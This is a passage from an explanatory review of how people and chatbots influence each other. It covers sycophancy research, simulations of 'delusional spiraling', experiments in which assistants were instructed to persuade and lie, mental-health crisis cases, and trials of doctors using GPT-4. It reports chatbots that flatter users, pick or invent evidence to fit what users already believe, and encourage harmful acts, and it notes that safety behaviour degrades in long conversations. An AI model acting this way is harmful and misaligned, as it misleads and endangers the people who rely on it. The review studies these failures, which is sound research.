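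The instructions had suggested several ways to do this:

- Ask about specific facts before asking for an overall answer, so that a wrong answer can't become an anchor.
- Start a new conversation and ask the question again in different words, or without the answer options.
- Put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question.
- Pick out facts from a long explanation and check, in a new conversation, whether the model still agrees with them.

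The woman with the headache could open a new chat, leave out the word "migraine", and ask what might cause a sudden headache with a stiff neck. This works against both her anchoring and the model's, because a model's earlier replies are part of its input and it tends to stay consistent with them. If the new answer differs from the old one, she knows that at least one of them is unreliable, but not which.

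The evidence that these techniques work is weak. All the participants received the same tips, so there was no comparison group. Recchia and colleagues also looked for successful questioning only in conversations that ended well. The other 120 conversations in which the model was wrong may have included just as much questioning. In Bowman's data, people who restarted the conversation on factual questions were more likely to end up wrong, but they may have restarted because the question was hard.

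Recchia's team also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. No participant's approach raised the score by the team's target of ten points. The best score, 84.9%, came from the approach of someone who had particularly long conversations. The researchers think the extra steps gave the model more chances to correct itself, and that this participant's questions were not especially clever.

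Cross-questioning will probably also become less useful as models improve. It detects errors that change from one attempt to the next, and GPT-3.5 often contradicted itself. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would pass all these checks.

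## How errors build up when person and model influence each other

Each message in a conversation depends partly on the one before it, so the person and the model can each pick up the other's mistakes. Whether a longer conversation corrects errors or adds to them depends on how often each turn corrects a wrong judgement and how often it makes a right one wrong.

### A simple model of repair and damage

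As an illustration, suppose that each turn repairs a wrong judgement with probability *g* and spoils a right one with probability *l*, and that neither probability ever changes. If accuracy is now *a*, then

accuracy after the next turn = *a*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *a*)*g*

Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at *p* = *g* / (*g* + *l*). Each turn multiplies the distance from *p* by (1 − *g* − *l*), so for a group that starts at accuracy *a*,

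**accuracy after *n* turns = *p* + (*a* − *p*)(1 − *g* − *l*)^*n***

If *g* is 0.10 and *l* is 0.05, *p* is about 67%.

| Turns | Group that starts at 80% | Group that starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 73% | 59% |
| 20 | 67% | 66% |

More turns move everyone's accuracy towards 67%, the break-even point given by the gain and loss rates, so they help only people who start below it. The break-even point stays the same however long the conversation lasts.

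A 5% risk per turn also adds up, so that after five turns, 19% of the judgements that started out right are wrong. Reducing *l* to 0.01 would raise *p* to 91%, and far more people would then benefit from continuing.

### When agreement changes the rates

Constant rates are unrealistic because what the person believes affects what the model writes. Suppose the woman with the sudden headache says it is probably a migraine. The chatbot agrees and adds that poor sleep can bring one on. She takes this as a second opinion, although it largely repeats her own, and asks which painkiller works best for migraines. Her question gives the model no reason to ask about her neck.

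Dohnány et al. call this kind of loop "bidirectional belief amplification". They argue that it can strengthen vulnerable users' harmful beliefs, deepen their attachment to the chatbot and further isolate them from other people.

In the simple model, growing confidence lowers *g*. If *g* starts at 0.10 and halves every turn, only about 19% of wrong judgements will be repaired, however long the conversation lasts. If *g* stays at 0.10, 41% will be repaired at least once within five turns.

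The loop can also protect right answers, since someone who starts out right and hears agreement becomes harder to mislead. The starting point can decide the outcome under mutual reinforcement, whereas with constant rates its influence fades as the conversation goes on.

### Learning a machine's bias

The best-known experiments on human–AI feedback did not use chatbots. In Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

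The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its own bias was also 3 points, but when they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every group as sad.

Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the classifier, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last block of trials, 61.4% of their initial answers were "more sad". They gave these initial answers before seeing the classifier's, so they had learned its bias and were not just deferring to it.

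People who worked with other people's answers showed no such shift. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who worked with the classifier. When Glickman and Sharot presented the classifier's answers as a person's, participants still learned the bias, but less strongly (55.3% in the last block).

In a second task, participants estimated what share of dots in a cloud were moving to the right, with help from several algorithms. They thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. People may therefore not notice that they are absorbing a bias.

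In these experiments, however, the classifier learned from one group and influenced another, and it never learned from the people it had influenced. Unlike a chatbot, it also gave no reasons and couldn't respond to anyone's opinion.

### Which side moves

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tracked the positions of both the person and the model. They gave American adults one of 50 topics with no right answer, such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Some participants read a fixed statement against their own view. Others debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The model had instructions to oppose them and, in one of the two chatbot groups, also had information about the participant's background and opinions.

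People's positions changed by 0.87 points on a five-point scale after a debate with the standard chatbot and by 0.75 after reading the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's position, measured by asking it for a rating after the debate, moved by 1.19 points, or 1.48 when it had personal information. In 89 of the 166 conversations, the gap between them narrowed mainly because the chatbot moved, and in 36 it narrowed mainly because the person did. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated how much.

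The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to label changes of position from one message to the next. Both sides changed position less often as the debates went on, which is another reason to doubt that the rates are constant. Personal stories, emotional appeals and logical arguments each shifted the model's position about 40% of the time. A patient who tells a vivid story about a relative's migraine might therefore sway a model as easily as one who reports a relevant symptom.

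The model's movement is not necessarily sycophancy. Jiang and colleagues had assigned GPT-4o its position, so some of the movement may have occurred because the instruction's influence weakened. A model should also change its position in response to a good argument, and because there were no right answers, the experiment can't show whether the arguments that moved GPT-4o were good or bad.

### What approval does to people

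The loop also requires people to become more confident when a model agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested this with disputes between people. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

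In the main live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a model for eight turns. Half talked to a model that endorsed what they had done, and half to one that disapproved. People with the approving model felt 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it, so the effect could continue through repeated use.

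Two other experiments, with 1,605 people in total, used imagined disputes and a single reply. Their effects were larger, with differences of 2.04 and 1.53 points in how strongly people felt they were in the right. This comparison gives no sign that the effect grows over several turns, but it is a poor test because people may be easier to sway about an imagined dispute than about one they lived through. Making the reply sound warmer or presenting it as written by a human did not detectably change its effect on people's judgements.

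The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Participants still often described the approving models as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as approval, but none of the experiments had a neutral condition. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants who felt no need to apologise may have been correct.

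### Examples that fit what the user already believes

A model can mislead someone without flattery or false statements if it picks evidence to match their opinion. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* proves this for users who update their beliefs correctly but think the evidence is an unbiased sample.

Suppose each user states a hypothesis, chosen with probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot produces an example as if that hypothesis were true. Averaged over all users, the examples match what they already expected to see, so the average belief in each hypothesis stays the same and the group gets no closer to the truth. But each user becomes more confident in her own hypothesis because she keeps receiving examples that fit it. Good's theorem about free information doesn't apply to these users because they are wrong about where the evidence comes from.

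The same paper tested the idea on 557 people, who worked with GPT-5.1 to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people in such tasks tend to guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and the chatbot gave them more sequences.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
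|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from sequences that obey the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

Another version had instructions to praise participants but none about which sequences to choose. Of the participants who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so praise alone didn't produce a lower rate than the default. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the tone.

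The comparison between default and random sequences was exploratory, and more people in the random group failed to give a final confidence rating. About 70% of the random group still didn't find the rule. People who saw random sequences mostly learned that their first guess was wrong, which would still be useful to a patient if it led her to see a doctor.

### Whether perfect reasoning would help

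Some people might avoid the loop by reasoning more carefully. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user who updates her beliefs perfectly. She starts at 50% on a yes/no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. On each turn:

1. She states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current beliefs.
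2. The chatbot sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports her stated opinion, and invents it if necessary.
4. She updates her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 turns for each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with an always sycophantic one. The rate was detectably higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

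Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem without removing it. The numbers in the simulation show why:

| Chatbot | Chance that the next fact supports the false answer, if she has just stated the false answer | The same chance, if she has just stated the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Truthful but always sycophantic | 64% | 16% |

While she is undecided, the second row averages 40%, the same as for an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure of the false answer, she states it so often that most of the facts she hears support it. If the first three facts she heard were misleading, she would be 77% sure of the false answer.

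Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often it is. She ended up 99% sure of the false answer much less often than the unsuspecting user. Her risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell at higher rates because frequent sycophancy is easier to detect. Some risk remained when the chatbot also had to be truthful, and true facts chosen to please her were harder to detect than invented ones.

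The result is less alarming for the warned user than the paper's title suggests. If she correctly understands how the chatbot might behave and starts at 50%, the rules of probability limit her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The large effects occur in the user who wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, and many real users may make the same mistake. Chandra and colleagues also point out that even a small increase in risk affects many people when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

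### Long conversations in a mental health crisis

Some people have come to serious harm during long exchanges with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues summarise press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. After weeks of conversation with a chatbot, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On its advice, he increased his drug use and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but this did not end their delusions at the time.

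By late 2025, the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300, according to the same summary. Reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him for months before his suicide, as Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports. In another case, described in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), ChatGPT did not encourage a 29-year-old woman to end her life, but it also did not alert anyone to the danger.

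Individual cases can show what a chatbot wrote and what happened afterwards, but not how common such harm is or what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more because of the illness, and the conversations may then make the illness worse.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the main estimates of frequency. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially because such conversations are rare and its detection system also flags some people who are not in crisis. The figures cover people who show signs of distress from any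 cause, so they do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its safety rules after many more messages. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

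In October, OpenAI reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. Clinicians who rated replies agreed on which were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so the right standard for the models is also somewhat uncertain.

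OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported in May that safe responses in long conversations had improved further, by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The company did not publish the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The May update also covered warning signs spread over several conversations. Starting a new chat removes the model's earlier mistakes from its input, but it can remove a user's earlier mention of suicide too. OpenAI therefore added short notes that carry serious safety concerns from one chat to another for a limited time. With these notes, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

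All of these results come from the company's own tests on deliberately difficult cases. They are evidence that developers can strengthen safeguards in long conversations, but they don't measure how many users are better off. Better handling of crises may not carry over to ordinary advice, since several 2026 models still gave in to persistent caregivers in the simulations by Mishra and colleagues.

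### Conversations that correct mistakes

People can learn accuracy as well as bias from a machine. Glickman and Sharot found that working with an accurate algorithm on the moving-dots task reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only that algorithm, errors fell by 3.6 points, and people became more accurate the longer they worked with it. They again gave their estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they weren't copying it.

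Telling a chatbot a false belief doesn't always strengthen that belief either. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but it had instructions to argue against those theories. Ordinary users who want their views tested usually have to ask. Users can also correct the model, as some of Recchia's participants did.

The accurate algorithm, the random number sequences and the arguments against conspiracy theories all gave people information that didn't depend on what they already believed. Learning the right answer afterwards can also provide such information, but may come too late for a single urgent decision. The woman with the headache needs something she can check during the conversation. If the chatbot asks her to bend her neck forward, what she finds will not depend on whether she thinks she has a migraine.

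## Whether people learn when to trust the AI

A person who can't check an answer during the conversation might still learn from experience which answers to rely on. Someone who has asked the same chatbot about ten health problems has some idea of how good it is, provided she later found out the correct diagnosis each time. In experiments, people learned quickly when they saw the right answer after each decision, but without that feedback, many kept following an assistant that had been wrong every time.

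### The judge–advisor experiment

Psychologists study how people use advice with an experiment called the judge–advisor system. A participant, the judge, makes a first judgement, receives advice and then makes a final judgement. If the answer is a number, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, researchers can calculate how far the judge moved towards the advice:

**weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)**

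*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of someone who first says 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. She has moved 5 of the 13 points towards the advice, so its weight is 0.38. The average weight is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, so people stay closer to their own judgement than to the advice. But an average of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved a little, or that three people in ten adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. On a question with two options, people can't move part of the way, so researchers count how often they switch to the advisor's answer when it differs from their own.

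Researchers measure learning by repeating the procedure with good and bad advisors. As people learn, they give the good advisor's advice more and more weight compared with the bad one's. The weight doesn't measure decision quality, because moving towards wrong advice makes a judgement worse.

People can learn something about an advisor without seeing the right answers. In Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, participants estimated the dates of historical events and came to rely more on the better advisors, although nobody told them the true dates. People can recognize some bad advice from general knowledge, such as a claim that the US constitution dates from 1450.

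Agreement can also be a clue to an advisor's accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 70% of two-option questions and her errors are unrelated to her advisors' errors. An advisor who is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 66% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. She therefore has some reason to prefer the advisor who agrees with her more often. But this doesn't work with a chatbot that shifts its answers towards her opinion, because it will agree with her however bad its advice is.

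In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) ran nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two computerised advisors and then chose between them. People who weren't shown the right answers could still tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, but they also favoured advisors that tended to agree with them. Given a choice between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one, people who had seen the right answers overwhelmingly chose the accurate one. Without the answers, people's preferences varied widely.

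### Five conversations with the same assistant

Jones and colleagues used this method to study chatbots in four preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and planned analyses recorded in advance. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool.

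Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered each one again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with each participant's answer in two of the four, so participants could not tell how accurate it was from how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant.

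The first two experiments involved 251 students and GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Students saw the right answer after every conversation in one experiment and never saw it in the other. The table gives the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question, which was one they were unsure about.

| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
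|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no difference to how much students relied on it. With feedback, students relied less on a bad assistant, but 61% still followed one they had just seen fail four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students were so unsure of their own answers.

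In the third experiment, described earlier, 420 students either talked to the assistant or saw one-line hints, and the assistant ended by arguing against an answer they had confidently got right. The researchers also randomly chose which students received feedback. The table shows the share of students who gave up their right answer.

| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
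| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the assistant with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, they followed the bad assistant slightly more often in conversation, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

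All eight figures are loss rates. Students learned to trust the assistant after it gave four good answers, and two-thirds of them then made a mistake by following its advice. Among students who had the same assistant but never saw the right answers, only 38% did so.

Participants may have been reasonable to defer to an assistant with a perfect record. When they were at least 90% confident in an answer at the start, they were wrong 45% of the time, so the assistant's record was a better guide than their own certainty. But they could learn from the feedback only how accurate the assistant was on average, not that its fifth answer was an exception.

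People relied heavily on the assistants from the start. In the first experiment, the always-wrong assistant won 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, its success rate did not change systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and is "lost rather than gained".

Students could notice that an assistant was unreliable and still follow its advice. In the second experiment, students without feedback thought the always-right assistant had made fewer errors than the always-wrong one, yet they followed both equally. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still adopted its last answer. A survey of trust alone would therefore have overstated how well students were protected from wrong advice.

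### Hints and human advisors

Conversation made the assistant more persuasive but did not clearly help students learn whether the assistant was reliable. With feedback, a good record also raised the success rate of hints, from 6% to 25%. Measured in odds, this effect was not detectably different from the effect of a good record in conversation. Students may have learned whether the assistant's answers tended to be right, as they would with a thermometer's readings, without developing personal trust in it.

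The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, with 263 adults recruited online as judges. All the judges saw the right answers, and the advisors were either always right or right half the time. Judges ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human advisor's in 65%. When judge and advisor disagreed in their first conversation, before the advisor had a track record, the AI persuaded 83% of judges and the human advisors persuaded 50%.

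A perfect record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisors. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The human advisors were other participants, so this result is weak evidence about whether people would trust a chatbot over their doctor. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and they often had to defend an answer they had rejected. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. A good record may have helped the human advisors less than it helped the AI because their explanations undermined it.

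### True arguments and flattery

People would depend less on feedback if they could judge an assistant's arguments for themselves. To test whether they can, Jones and colleagues combined the conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's record could not explain the result. The assistant won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one.

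The advantage was about one percentage point for someone who was 50% confident beforehand and 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. Participants were that confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and people are probably even less sure about the questions they take to a chatbot.

In the conversations without feedback, students often rejected the always-wrong assistant's early arguments, but this didn't make them more sceptical of it. On the last question, they followed it as readily as other students followed the always-right assistant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that an assistant is unreliable.

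Flattery was the tactic most consistently linked with persuasion. The odds that the AI would win a disagreement were about 2.5 times as high if it flattered the participant in its opening message, after accounting for what the participant had written first. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, although it flattered people in 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

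In the first three experiments, students who enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a subject were not.

### From reasoning puzzles to real decisions

Participants in these experiments faced no consequences for their answers and earned no extra money for being right. Someone deciding about surgery might question an assistant more closely or look for evidence elsewhere. The conversations were also short, averaging about a minute in the first experiment, and all five took place in one session. Over months of use, people could learn more about when to trust the AI.

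The assistants had instructions to persuade, and to lie if that helped. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, and after making a mistake it may express doubt or withdraw the claim when the user objects. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often people would accept an ordinary chatbot's mistakes. The finding that people did not learn without feedback depends less on these instructions, although a chatbot that admitted its mistakes would provide some feedback.

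Learning when to trust a real assistant is also much harder than learning to distrust one that is always wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives good advice in 95% of conversations. Even with perfect feedback, 77% of users would see no error in their first five conversations, and 36% would see none in their first 20. The chatbot's record would give these users good reason to trust it, and they would be poorly prepared for its first bad answer.

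A chatbot that does well at one kind of task may do badly at another. The models in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition in 95% of complete cases but chose the right action in only 56%. A patient who learned from experience that such a model was good at naming conditions could easily trust it too much when it advises on whether to go to hospital.

People can learn to distinguish an AI's good answers from its bad ones if it gives them a useful signal. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer to a visual question and its stated confidence, asked whether the AI was right, and then showed them the correct result each time. The AI's confidence was the only real clue. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten of 50.

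People found it harder to learn when to trust the AI if high confidence meant that it was probably wrong. In that case, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. The experiment took about nine minutes and involved no conversation. The AI's confidence was so informative that a perfect judge could have scored 97%, whereas a chatbot that sounds equally sure of its right and wrong answers gives users no comparable signal to learn from.

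### Decisions that do not reveal the right answer

Many high-stakes decisions provide feedback late, partially or never:

- **Finance:** A 40-year-old who moves her pension into shares on a chatbot's advice may not know the result until she retires. Even then, a good return could reflect a rising market more than good advice.
- **Medicine:** If the woman with the sudden headache stays at home and the pain passes, she learns that she got through the night. She doesn't learn whether she had a migraine or a small bleed that could be followed by a larger one.
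- **Law:** A defendant who accepts a plea bargain never finds out whether a jury would have acquitted him.

In each case, the person sees at most the result of the option they chose. People can therefore come to trust bad advice, especially when serious outcomes are rare. If 4% of people with a certain headache have a bleed, as in the earlier example, a chatbot that tells all of them to stay at home will seem right to most of them.

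The need for correct answers also limits technical remedies such as the algorithm by Noorani and colleagues that caps counterfactual harm. A hospital can get some of these answers by following up its patients and comparing each diagnosis with later test results, but a person at home has to look for other evidence.

### Patients over four weeks

For *More than Decision Support* (2026), Cao, Ji and colleagues followed 25 patients in China who used chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek while seeking care for conditions from kidney stones to cancer. The patients kept diaries for four weeks and then gave interviews. Of 587 diary entries about a consultation, 478 involved only a chatbot, 80 both a chatbot and a clinician, and 29 only a clinician.

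Many patients checked their doctor's advice against a chatbot's, and the chatbot's against the doctor's. Patients felt more confident in the doctor's advice when the two agreed, and compared the reasons or asked again when the two disagreed. One woman's doctor recommended a light and ozone treatment, but her chatbot advised against more than one seven-day course. She decided to stop after one and raised this with the doctor, who accepted it as an option. Another patient consulted several chatbots because she did not trust one alone.

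These checks can provide some of the missing feedback, but only if the opinions are independent. Two chatbots trained on similar text may make the same mistake. A doctor's opinion may also depend on what the chatbot told the patient to report. One patient learned the typical symptoms of a middle-ear infection from a chatbot, suspected she had one and described an obvious popping sound to her doctor. He examined her again and confirmed the diagnosis, so his opinion rested partly on physical evidence. Cao and colleagues warn that a faulty analysis could instead lead a patient to stress irrelevant symptoms and leave out important ones.

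Some answers went unchecked. A chatbot told one woman that harmless changes last a day or two, while those caused by disease last more than three days and come with abdominal pain. She concluded that hers were harmless. Patients did notice some signs of unreliability, such as advice that contradicted what the same chatbot had written the day before.

Trust could grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. All 25 patients described getting emotional support from chatbots, and more than half of the diary entries mentioned it. One patient at first saw her chatbot as a machine reciting rules, but by her 25th entry she compared it to an old friend. Cao and colleagues worry about "misplaced calm", in which a gentle, thorough explanation delays urgent care.

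The study did not assess whether the advice was correct or whether patients' decisions improved, so it can't show whether their trust became better calibrated. The patients were mostly young women who were used to AI, and the researchers excluded ten people whose diaries had too little detail or were off topic. Short hospital appointments and limited primary care in China may also have made chatbots more useful to these patients than to patients elsewhere.

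### Satisfaction over repeated use

When the right answer is unavailable, users may judge an AI by how satisfied they feel. *Satisfaction in human-DSS interaction is interactively modulated by broad DSS representations* (Musicò, Fraboni and colleagues, 2026) tested what affects satisfaction over repeated use. The 101 participants made 40 everyday decisions, ten with each of four simulated decision aids. In one scenario, a tourist in Rome had to choose between breathable and waterproof shoes. After each decision, participants learned the outcome and rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100.

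Satisfaction depended most on the outcome of each decision, averaging 79.6 after a good outcome and 37.1 after a bad one. Although people saw every outcome, they were also more satisfied when the aid agreed with them (68.6) than when it disagreed (48.1). An aid's general tendency to agree made no detectable difference, but people were slightly more satisfied with aids that usually did well (59.3) than with those that usually did badly (57.4).

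A good record also made disagreement easier to accept. When an aid disagreed and the outcome was good, people were about 8 points more satisfied if the aid usually did well. This suggests they had learned something about the aid's quality.

The study's design probably exaggerates the importance of agreement. In every disagreement that Musicò and colleagues analysed, the aid's choice overrode the person's, so people may have disliked losing control more than hearing another opinion. The two aids also had similar records, with good outcomes in six of the good aid's ten decisions and four of the bad aid's ten. The aids were not chatbots and the stakes were low, so the size of the effect may be different in a conversation about treatment.

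### Loss of skill

Repeated use could also weaken a person's own judgement, which would make the AI's mistakes harder to notice. The best-known medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall. The AI also only detected growths in images and did not converse with the doctors.

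In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave secondary-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chat version did better during practice, but on a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

Those students were still learning a skill, whereas the Polish doctors already had one. An AI can also improve people's own judgement, as the accurate algorithm did in Glickman and Sharot's moving-dots task. Patients who never learned to diagnose a headache have little skill to lose. The risk of losing skill is greater for the doctors, lawyers and financial advisers whom others rely on to catch a chatbot's errors.

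## Doctors with a conversational AI: the randomized trials

Doctors know better than patients which facts matter and which suggestions are plausible, so they should get more out of a chatbot than the public did in the Oxford trial. In randomized trials, AI advice has usually raised doctors' scores on test cases, mostly by 2 to 20 percentage points. But none of these trials has shown doctors with an AI doing better than the same AI alone, and doctors do worse when the AI's advice is wrong.

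### Free access to a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. In late 2023, the researchers recruited 50 American doctors, about half of them still in specialist training. All the doctors could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. A random half could also use GPT-4 as they liked, but received no training in how to prompt it.

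The doctors had an hour for up to six cases, all adapted from real patients. The cases had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in.

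Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so GPT-4 may have lowered scores slightly or raised them moderately. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% when the researchers gave it the complete cases and a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its estimated advantage over the doctors without AI was 16 points (interval 2 to 30). That estimate is imprecise because it comes from three runs through the same six cases.

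The doctors had not simply ignored the chatbot. Three transcripts were lost, but the other 22 show that every doctor used it.

### Treatment decisions

The same team found a clearer benefit when doctors had to decide what to do for a patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 doctors five cases between November 2023 and April 2024. Again, a randomly chosen half had access to GPT-4 as well as their normal resources.

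Such decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be best for someone with a short life expectancy. Doctors received each case in sections and couldn't change earlier answers when they learned new facts. For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on a list of what deserved credit. The lists were so thorough that a score of 40% was neither a pass nor a fail.

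Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%, an estimated difference of 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2). The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case (17 to 221 seconds longer). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors who used it.

Graders gave credit for good points and took nothing off for bad ones, which favours long answers. The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, therefore includes an analysis that adjusts for length, which reduces the advantage to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). This adjustment may remove some real benefit, since a doctor who thinks of more considerations will write more. The share of answers that could have caused severe harm was almost the same in both groups, at 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

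### Two assessments and a synthesis

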